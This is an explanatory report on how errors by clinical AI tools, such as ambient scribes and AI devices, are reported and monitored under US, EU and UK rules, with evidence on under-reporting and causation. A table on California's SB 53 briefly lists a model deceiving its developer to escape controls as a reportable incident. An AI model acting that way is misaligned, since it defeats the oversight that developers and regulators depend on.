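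Supporters of reporting to a regulator often argue that it can compare products. The FDA may be able to make comparisons that the public cannot, because it can ask manufacturers for more information. The public reports in MAUDE, its device database, are a poor basis for comparison. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to compare event rates across devices or over time. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody records how often people use each device. Researchers who have read reports about AI devices have also often struggled to tell whether the AI was at fault.

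In March 2026 the agency launched a replacement, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). FDA staff had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases, which together cost about $37 million a year to run. The new system started with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add medical devices by the end of May. That may have taken longer, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still described MAUDE as receiving monthly updates. A single database may make reports easier to search, but the launch didn't change who must report.

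Reports about AI are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for AI devices in the official databases of several countries. Most databases had no label for AI, so the researchers started with products they already knew, looked up their product codes and screened other devices with similar codes. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but the researchers doubted that some of the products belonged on it. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were usually in separate databases too. If the FDA wants AEMS to help with AI errors, adding a field for AI would be a sensible start.

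### AI tools that aren't medical devices

All these duties depend on whether the tool is a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from that category, including hospital administrative software and decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions, so software that advises patients doesn't qualify. Finally, it must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

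The FDA published new guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor only one recommendation generally counted as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| Tool | Usual position under US law | Must anyone report its errors to the FDA? |
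|---|---|---|
| AI reader for X-rays or scans | Device | Yes, if the event meets the rules above |
| Decision support whose basis a doctor can review | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | No |
| Urgent alert, such as a sepsis warning | May be a device if staff can't properly review its basis | Only if it is a device |
| Ambient scribe that only drafts notes | Generally not a device | No |
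| General chatbot not sold for diagnosis or treatment | Generally not a device | No |

In the penicillin case, neither the clinic nor the vendor would normally have to report the error to the FDA. The woman or her doctor could still send a voluntary report, but the agency might have no authority to act on it. The law classifies tools mainly by their intended use, so a missing allergy can fall outside the reporting rules even if it kills the patient.

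A vendor's marketing can change whether a tool counts as a medical device. An AI scribe may become one if its vendor starts selling it as a way to diagnose disease. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot for a diagnosis doesn't make it a device, because the developer never offered it for that purpose.

### Device reports and the AI Act in the European Union

European device law puts the main duty on the manufacturer, which must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if the patient died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. The deadline is two days for a serious threat to public health. These rules cover incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, so they can include near misses. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in the number or severity of lesser incidents if the rise could affect the balance of the device's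 benefits and risks.

Under EU law, member states are expected to encourage doctors and patients to report device incidents, and some countries require these reports. But when Ong and colleagues reviewed the databases in May 2025, each country still kept its own records, and the part of the shared European database meant for such incidents wasn't running.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and within 10 if someone may have died because of the system. If the system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. For example, if a hospital discovered that an AI device gave patients of one ethnic group lower priority for treatment, Article 73 could require the provider to report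 it even if nobody had yet been physically injured.

Article 73 won't affect hospitals much for some time. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, an ambient scribe that isn't a device would probably fall outside Article 73, since drafting clinical notes isn't a listed high-risk use.

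The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 10 days for reporting a death and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health.

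This duty could cover the penicillin reaction if the scribe ran on a large enough model, because serious harm to one person can trigger it. But the model developer would have nothing to report until the clinic told the vendor and the vendor told the developer.

### The Yellow Card scheme in Britain

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Health professionals and the public can use it to voluntarily report suspected problems with medicines or medical devices to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Manufacturers must report serious incidents involving their devices, and rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 set deadlines for these reports similar to the EU's.

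The status of ambient scribes is clearer in England than in the United States. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance, a tool that only turns speech into text probably isn't a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarize a consultation probably is. If the woman with the penicillin allergy had gone to a clinic in Manchester, the vendor would probably have had to report her reaction to the MHRA, and her doctor could also have submitted a Yellow Card.

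She would still have had trouble learning about the product from official records. Ong and colleagues found that the MHRA's public register didn't disclose device names. The agency is also reconsidering its approach to AI, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

### Laws aimed at catastrophes

California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report incidents, but neither law would cover the penicillin reaction. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to firms that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

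| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The penicillin case |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a person is hurt or dies | Nobody tampered with the model |
| A "catastrophic risk" leads to harm | The law means risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
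| The developer loses control of the model, and a person is hurt or dies | The scribe drafted a note, as the clinic had asked |
| The model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The scribe made an omission and did not try to escape any controls |

SB 53 probably wouldn't apply even if the same fault harmed 60 patients at different clinics. The injuries would have to come from a single incident, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

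New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report. The penicillin reaction would not be reportable under it either, for the same reasons. Legislators didn't write either law to cover clinical errors, but a hospital manager who hears that California now requires AI incident reports could easily assume that the requirement covers errors by her hospital's scribe.

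### Four choices in designing a system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave the state broader advice before it passed SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for help developing the state's approach after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. The report doesn't support or oppose any particular bill. It identifies four choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make: which events people report, what information they include, who reports, and who receives the reports. The last column below applies the advice to clinical AI.

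| Choice | Advice from Bommasani and colleagues | A possible rule for clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which events | Start with a narrow set of harms and revise it as reports come in | Deaths and serious injuries, adding near misses later if the agency can handle them |
| What information | Use a standard form and ask for more detail about severe events | Product, version, date, AI output and what happened to the patient |
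| Who reports | Require reports from developers and invite them from users | Require reports from vendors and invite them from clinicians and patients |
| Who receives them | Share reports with agencies that have the relevant expertise and authority | Send them to the health regulator, which can share anonymous findings with other firms |

The third choice needs some adjustment for health care, because a hospital may know about an injury when the vendor doesn't. A new reporting system for AI scribes could copy the US rule that hospitals must notify the manufacturer of a medical device, without asking hospitals to investigate the software.

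Bommasani and colleagues also suggest excusing developers from some reporting requirements if they test their products enough before release and publish a summary of the results. This seems less suitable for clinical AI. A vendor might test an AI scribe on thousands of recorded consultations and still not discover that doctors in a busy clinic sign its notes without reading them. The many recalls of high-risk devices are another reason not to treat testing as a substitute for reports.

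They also recommend using existing regulatory authority where possible when deciding who should receive reports. This works for an AI image reader because the FDA already oversees it, but it leaves a gap for AI scribes. The FDA has the expertise to handle reports about scribes but often lacks the authority, while California's emergency office has authority over some model developers but no particular knowledge of drug allergies.

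### The cost of reports and the time they take

The objection about burden is strongest when a rule covers too many events. In the invented example of pooled reporting, each hospital omitted one allergy about every four weeks. At that rate, about 6,000 American hospitals would have 1,500 omissions a week, or 78,000 a year. Having to report every one would create a lot of work for a single kind of error, and most might never harm anyone.

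Bommasani and colleagues reply that a firm has to file a report only when an event occurs, and that regulators can ask for less paperwork when the event is minor. They concede that reviewing reports can be expensive. The US cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting program, for example, may cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits likely far exceed the operating costs. A duty to report only deaths and serious injuries would cost much less than collecting every omission, but it would leave out most near misses, which hospitals could continue to send to a confidential body.

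The FDA needs enough staff to read the reports it receives. At a meeting in October 2026, covered in RAPS's *Tarver*, FDA device officials said they were working to rebuild their staff after job cuts the previous year. Manufacturers also cause delays. A study covered in Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026) found late and incomplete reports and an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

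Even a prompt regulator would be slow compared with the pace of software updates. If a vendor releases a new version every 13 weeks, a report that takes 44 days to reach the FDA is delayed by about half the time between releases before anyone at the agency reads it. The five-day rule helps in urgent cases, but the manufacturer usually has to recognize the urgency.

Legislators may be able to close the gap in coverage by requiring vendors to report deaths and serious injuries without requiring them to get approval first. Vendors have reason to fear that treating every scribe as a medical device would force small firms through a long review before they could sell anything, but Bommasani and colleagues note that a reporting system doesn't have to bring other obligations with it. If legislators required only reporting, however, the agency would know about the missing allergies but couldn't order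 the vendor to correct the scribe. It would then have little more power than ECRI.

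## Whether staff notice and report AI errors

Any system for reporting AI errors, whether run by a hospital, developer, independent body or regulator, depends on people noticing errors and reporting them. Skeptics doubt this happens often enough to rely on. Raj Ratwani, who called MedStar's own reporting option a weak solution, said at the event covered by Healthcare Innovation that people "generally are not very good at these vigilance-type tasks".

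Staff have to notice that something is wrong, realize that an AI tool was involved and then take the time to report it. Suppose they notice a third of a tool's serious errors, connect half of those to the AI and report a fifth of the ones they connect. The hospital will then receive reports of one in 30 serious errors (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/5). Even if a simpler form doubled the last figure, 14 in 15 serious errors would go unreported.

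Staff also notice obvious errors, such as "plant care", more easily than a wrong dose that looks plausible. Reports may therefore mostly cover errors that staff were already catching. Skeptics would rather put the effort into testing and monitoring the tool on a schedule than wait for complaints.

### A test with AI-drafted messages

The best evidence for the skeptics comes from a simulation by researchers at MedStar, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes,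 as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Five noticed the ketoacidosis, which fits Ratwani's statement that 75% of doctors missed the error in a draft. Afterward, 90% of the 20 doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe, so most would have had no reason to file a report.

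The researchers suspected that the 14 good drafts had made the doctors less watchful, because people tend to check a machine less carefully the more reliable it is. If so, a better tool could produce far fewer reports without becoming any safer. Suppose a tool makes ten serious errors in 1,000 messages and doctors catch six of them, so four reach patients. An improved version makes five errors, but the doctors trust it more and catch one. Four errors still reach patients, but the number that anyone could report has fallen from six to one.

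This was a small study, and no real patient depended on the replies. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. Clinicians may also be more selective about using AI drafts at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from a large New York health system, where 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the AI drafts.

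A doctor who ignores a bad AI draft protects the patient and may save time, but leaves no report of the error. According to an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors might spend longer correcting AI drafts than writing replies themselves. Reporting the draft would take even more time.

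Human review can still catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in health care, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces wrong words that a reader can see. The paper also warns that omissions may be harder to spot, because the reader has to recognize what is absent. The missing penicillin allergy is an omission.

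### Errors in ambient scribe notes

Audits give some idea of how many errors staff could report. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial in the summer of 2024, in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The doctors rated 356 drafts from their own consultations and found that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation.

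Most of the errors were mild or moderate, but the doctors judged that 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In one, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor hadn't planned. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. This is a rough estimate because the doctors had volunteered for the trial and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had requested.

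When asked to check drafts, the Davis doctors found something wrong with about a third of them. In the study by Dai and colleagues, doctors who could comment at any time left written feedback on fewer than 1% of encounters. The products and clinics differed, but the gap is large enough to matter. Entering a rating took the Davis doctors a median of 38 seconds, so a hospital could reasonably ask each doctor to rate a few notes on a particular day.

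Even the Davis figures may be too low, because a doctor who forgot that a patient had mentioned an allergy wouldn't have counted it as missing. Ratwani said that MedStar saw multiple errors in every encounter when it evaluated AI scribes. But evaluators who count every small discrepancy will find more errors than doctors who are looking for dangerous ones.

Error counts also depend on the unit of measurement. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues that counted errors by sentence. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counted individual pieces of information, such as a drug's name or strength, in the simulated test that included the prawn allergy.

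| Study | What people or software checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 draft notes, rated by the doctors who saw the patients | 5.3% of notes had a potentially serious error |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, checked by AI models | 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences, checked by clinicians | 1.47% hallucination rate and 3.45% omission rate |
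| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | 2,160 pieces of information, compared with a human's record | 2% were wrong or missing |

If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of being invented, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invention (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 26%). A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates should check that both counted the same thing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found that all of them left something out.

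### Harm that hospitals didn't record

Hospitals were missing most harm to patients long before they adopted AI scribes. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice identified cases of harm among Medicare patients and then checked whether hospitals knew about them. The first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that incident reporting systems had captured an estimated 14% of these cases.

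Hospital administrators said staff hadn't thought 61% of the events were reportable. Another 25% were the kinds of events staff usually reported, but they hadn't done so in these cases. According to AHRQ PSNet's 2012 entry of the same name, staff hadn't voluntarily reported any of the "never events" in the sample, which are errors so serious that they should never happen.

HHS OIG returned to the subject in 2025 with *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which concerned patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions in 2023 about 266 harm events. They had captured 94 of them (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspectors couldn't tell what had happened with the other 16%. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. For another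 18%, recording that kind of event wasn't standard practice at the hospital.

The drop from 86% of events missed to 49%, which TechTarget described as an improvement, comes from two studies that measured different things. The first counted an event as captured only if it reached the incident reporting system, while the second also counted events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). Staff may therefore be reporting little more than they did before. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* says only that hospitals "may have improved".

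Hospitals often changed nothing after they captured an event. Inspectors had enough information to assess the follow-up to 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that government rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but hospitals had reported only five.

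These studies support the skeptics' view that hospitals shouldn't depend on staff reports, although the studies weren't about AI. Staff probably report an even smaller share of AI errors, because most of those errors don't injure anyone. Reviewing medical records won't find all the unreported errors, because a near miss like the corrected penicillin note doesn't show up in the chart.

### Why people who notice an error may not report it

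ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in hospital quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

We can't tell from these figures how common AI errors are. ECRI published them while asking hospitals to send it reports about AI, and didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the respondents. Some may work at the same hospital, and others may rarely deal with AI. Ambient scribes were the most familiar tool, but only 37% of respondents had encountered one. It's still worrying that 35% were unsure, since many of these people are responsible for knowing what goes wrong in their hospitals.

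Radiologists have used AI for longer than most doctors, and some have tried to collect its errors. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe between April and June 2024. Several said it was hard to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently, even when the software had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, because it was extra work with little benefit to them.

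One radiologist said that making doctors click a button for every scan made little sense when a main reason for buying AI was to reduce the workload. Another said the clicks gave a biased picture, since some people never click and "you often click the errors rather than the normals". A hospital can't calculate an error rate from these clicks, but it can learn from the individual errors.

The radiologists also didn't always know what counted as an error worth reporting. One said the profession needed to define an "AI adverse event" before it could set up a system for reporting such events to vendors. The same radiologist said the vendor hadn't set up a way to send feedback.

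Some hospitals had made reporting easier. Radiologists could save a questionable case in a folder or scan a QR code that opened a short form. A local AI lead, with time set aside for the work, then reviewed the cases and told everyone what was causing the errors. One radiologist had found that people kept sending feedback only if they regularly heard what had been done with it.

Chow and colleagues interviewed people who were already interested in AI. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and knew nine of them professionally. Ten of the 16 interviewees weren't yet monitoring AI in regular use. If these interviewees struggled to get errors recorded, a busy department with no AI lead would probably do worse.

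Fear of blame can also stop staff from reporting errors. ECRI ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth in its 2026 list of patient safety concerns, covered in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). It cited complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff don't feel safe speaking up. A better form could simplify reporting, and a confidential body could help staff feel safer, but neither would have helped the 15 doctors who didn't notice the ketoacidosis.

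### Checking a sample of outputs

A hospital can regularly check some of a tool's outputs instead of waiting for staff to report errors. For an AI scribe, a reviewer would compare a random sample of draft notes with the recordings. The hospital knows how many notes the reviewer checked, so it can calculate an error rate and see whether the rate rises after an update.

This works well for common errors and poorly for rare ones. If an error occurs in a proportion *p* of notes, a reviewer who spots every error would need to read ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) notes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The last column uses the average of 4.5 minutes that clinicians in a simulation took to edit a draft, as cited in *For the record*.

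| How often the error occurs | Notes to check | Time at 4.5 minutes a note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 note in 20 | 59 | About 4 hours |
| 1 note in 200 | 598 | About 45 hours |
| 1 note in 20,000 | About 60,000 | About 4,500 hours |

A hospital could easily find an error that affects one note in 20, but searching for the omission in the earlier example, which affects one note in 20,000, would take far too much work. A doctor's report is much more useful for errors that rare, because she has already found a note with the error.

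The reviewer also needs the recording or transcript, since a finished note looks complete even without the allergy. When no recording is available, a hospital may have to ask the doctor who was in the room. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on clinicians in this way, asking them to check a random selection of their own notes and report what they found. This is cheaper than an independent review, but it again depends on doctors noticing the errors.

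Software can do some of the checking. One American radiologist in Chow and colleagues' study used a program to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and list the cases where the AI's result differed, so people had to review only those. Others distrusted this approach because the program could misread a report, and the hospital would then not know which of the two systems was wrong.

Vendors can also measure how much doctors edit the drafts. At Davis, the vendor could supply this measure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes because of technical problems. Doctors left 14.9% of the measured notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching these figures for signs that doctors are becoming less careful, but a rise in unedited notes could also mean that the scribe has improved.

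A doctor or pharmacist who reports an error may know that the patient took the drug, that the screen hid the warning, or that a colleague had been using the tool for something the hospital never approved. Even a perfect review of the draft wouldn't show these facts.

### Repeating the same test

Another option is to retest AI tools after approval. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, a US health policy think tank, would have manufacturers of certain AI devices periodically rerun the tests they used to get their products approved. They would test less often if the results stayed stable.

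This would take little extra work because the manufacturer already has the test cases and the correct answers. Hospitals wouldn't need to see the product's code, and the manufacturer wouldn't need new patient data. Paragon schedules its checks by date, but participants in Chow and colleagues' study thought any change in hardware or software should trigger a new check. For a scribe with frequent releases, testing each version before doctors use it makes more sense than waiting for a scheduled date.

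A fixed test can quickly show that an update has broken something that used to work, but it can't reveal problems it doesn't cover, such as errors with a new drug or an unfamiliar accent. Paragon itself mentions a sepsis prediction tool from Epic that performed much worse in a 2021 hospital study than its developer had reported. Rerunning the developer's original test might have produced the same good results. A vendor could also adjust its product to pass a test it knows in advance, which is a reason to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. The test suite that Ratwani wants for hospitals would need the same precautions.

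Paragon proposes a different method for products that are unpredictable by design, which would include many tools built on language models. Hospitals that use the same device would share summary data through a registry. Software would search health records for wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining performance, then alert the manufacturer, the hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA. The proposal covers medical devices, so it would leave out most American ambient scribes unless hospitals and vendors chose to include them. The registry would also depend partly on staff, because software can't find a safety event that nobody recorded.

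### ECRI's work for the FDA

On November 18, 2026, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in Las Vegas that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management, ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure how the devices perform over time. Schabacker said ECRI's reporting network had also begun receiving reports about AI.

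He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, and the details come only from his remarks. It's too early to judge the framework, but measuring performance inside hospitals could reveal problems that the manufacturer's test data would miss. Having both projects might also help ECRI connect them. For example, if several hospitals reported that an image reader was missing small fractures, ECRI could ask the participating hospitals to measure how often it missed them.

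Schabacker also questioned how much protection hospitals get from requiring a clinician to look at an AI-read X-ray. A quick glance may satisfy the rule without catching many errors, so he wants hospitals to decide what the reviewer should check and to audit whether the check works. A hospital could run this audit by giving doctors test cases with known errors, as in the message study, but it shouldn't plant errors in real patients' records.

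### How to find the right mix

Nobody has yet shown how a hospital should divide its money between reporting and monitoring. A useful study would run both on the same notes. In an invented example, reviewers check every note a clinic wrote in a month against its recording and find 40 serious errors. The clinic's doctors report ten that month, eight of which the reviewers also found.

The reviewers found eight of the ten errors that the doctors reported, which suggests that they found about 80% of all the serious errors. The total would then be about 50 (40 ÷ 0.8), of which the doctors reported about 20%. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the two groups find errors independently. If both tend to find the obvious ones, the true total is higher than 50.

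The study should look closely at the two errors that only the doctors reported. If both were trivial, the hospital could rely mainly on the reviewers. But if one was a wrong dose caused by the way the scribe's draft moved into the prescription software, the reviewers might never have found it by comparing notes with recordings. The study should also record how much staff time each method took and whether each discovery led to a correction, since hospitals in the inspector general's sample often found harm and did nothing about it.

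A larger trial could randomly assign some clinics to a reporting flag alone and others to a flag plus a monthly sample of notes. Independent reviewers would check notes from both groups to see which clinics corrected more of the serious errors and how quickly each group noticed a faulty software update. Researchers could also repeat the message study with some doctors writing their own replies and others receiving different proportions of faulty AI drafts. That would show whether doctors miss more with AI drafts than without them, and whether they become less watchful as the drafts improve.

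## Whether a report can show that the AI was the cause

An incident report may show that a patient was harmed while a hospital was using an AI tool, but not that the tool caused the harm. An investigator would have to establish that the output was wrong, that it changed what someone did, and that this change hurt the patient. In the invented penicillin case, the transcript could prove that the scribe left the allergy out of the note. But if the colleague who prescribed the penicillin never opened the note, the omission made no difference. Something the woman ate could also have made her throat swell.

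A vendor that gets the cause of an error wrong may spend weeks rewriting its instructions to a model when the speech recognition was at fault, and a hospital that wrongly blames its doctors will go on using a faulty tool.

Most of the public evidence comes from MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports. Several research groups have reviewed its reports on AI devices to see what went wrong. They found little that applies directly to ambient scribes, which generally aren't devices under US law.

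### What researchers found in MAUDE

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an early analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 on 25 devices that used machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). The researchers checked approval documents and marketing material to confirm that each device used machine learning. Two of them independently classified every event, then resolved their disagreements.

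One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mostly because of mechanical and electrical faults such as an arm that moved without a command. The researchers attributed only 25 reports, or 9%, mainly to an error by the algorithm. These errors included insulin doses that were higher than expected and wrong measurements of blood flow.

Another 18 reports were about how people had used the device. Ten of these (56%) involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device problems (13%). In several cases, people having a heart attack checked a home heart monitor, which reported a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer called these events user errors.

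The gap between 56% and 13% doesn't prove that misuse is four times as dangerous as a faulty device, because people may rarely report their own mistakes when nobody was hurt, while manufacturers must report malfunctions that could cause harm in future. Manufacturers, which have an interest in blaming the user, also wrote 241 of the 266 reports. All the devices worked with images or signals such as heart tracings, so the reports are early evidence about older technology.

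*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter together accounted for 594 of the reports. Most reports about the machine described a misidentified microbe, which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong antibiotic. But the researchers often couldn't tell how serious the mistake was or whether the AI caused it.

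None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% didn't give its date. Information was missing more often than in reports about other devices. Some of the missing details probably couldn't be recovered, since the maker of the glucose meter wrote that one customer had refused to help it troubleshoot.

A field could mislead even when it was filled in. Manufacturers had classified two events as deaths of people who used the glucose meter, but neither report gave any reason to think the meter was involved. In another event, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed it as an injury, then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues found many similar user errors among the malfunction reports, such as a customer's use of expired test strips, but they didn't count them.

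More recently, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the text of 1,841 reports filed up to July 2025 and had it classify them without seeing the manufacturers' codes. Human reviewers then looked at a sample where the model's codes differed from the manufacturers', without knowing which were which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the model's description of the problem 74% of the time. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only about 76% of these descriptions, so people can reach different conclusions from the same text.

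The model's codes attributed to hardware some problems that the manufacturers' codes had attributed to software. The second most common problem was a poor-quality image in the manufacturers' codes but a defective component in the model's, largely because many reports about one ultrasound system described a broken probe. Anyone who relied on the manufacturers' codes might have suspected the image processing.

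In one report from this collection, a woman with a suspected stroke died during an MRI scan. She couldn't understand the staff's instructions, and a technician who came in to ask her to keep still found that she had vomited and stopped breathing. The report mentioned the coil around her head and a camera positioned so that staff couldn't see her distress. The death counts as an event involving an AI device because the scanner is on the FDA's list, but nothing in the passages Li and colleagues quote suggests that AI contributed.

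Neither Babic and colleagues nor Li and colleagues counted how many events the AI itself had caused, and they couldn't have done so from the standard codes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into the 27 main categories of an international coding system, which puts AI in the same category as ordinary software. The text of a report doesn't always show whether the AI was the cause either. The reports that Li and colleagues examined averaged about 120 words, and the shortest had four.

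A lack of reports is also inconclusive. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may have been safe or little used, or their problems may have gone unreported. Babic and colleagues point to a hospital monitoring platform with only two reports, both describing a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

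### Surgical navigation before and after an AI update

A jump in reports after an update looks like stronger evidence, because the same device can be compared before and after the change. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations and had such a jump. Tuoi Tre News also ran the article, under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

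TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. According to the reports, one surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

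Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. But if surgeons had also used TruDi nine times as often after the update, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The Reuters article doesn't give the number of operations surgeons performed with either version. Publicity or lawsuits could also have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event.

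According to the company, TruDi's AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Navigation systems can track instruments without AI, so a tracking fault unrelated to the AI could have led to the same complaints. The AI might also have contributed to injuries without making an error, for example if surgeons trusted the suggested path and paid less attention to the anatomy.

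The two stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent, the company that sold TruDi, denies this. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the device or its AI and any injury. Integra is right that the FDA reports don't establish a link, but the reports also lack the information needed to rule one out.

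The lawsuits might produce better evidence. Reuters couldn't see the surgeon's records, which the court had placed under a protective order. Records from a single operation, showing where the system placed an instrument and where the injury occurred, could reveal more about the cause than many short reports. Investigators would also need to know whether the AI feature was on. To judge the update as a whole, they could compare injuries per operation over the same months at hospitals that installed it and hospitals that still used the old version.

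The investigation also covered devices other than TruDi. Tuoi Tre News gives a total of at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 of these reports, about 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the other 1,286 may still have involved AI, since a nurse who sees a wrong reading may not know what produced it.

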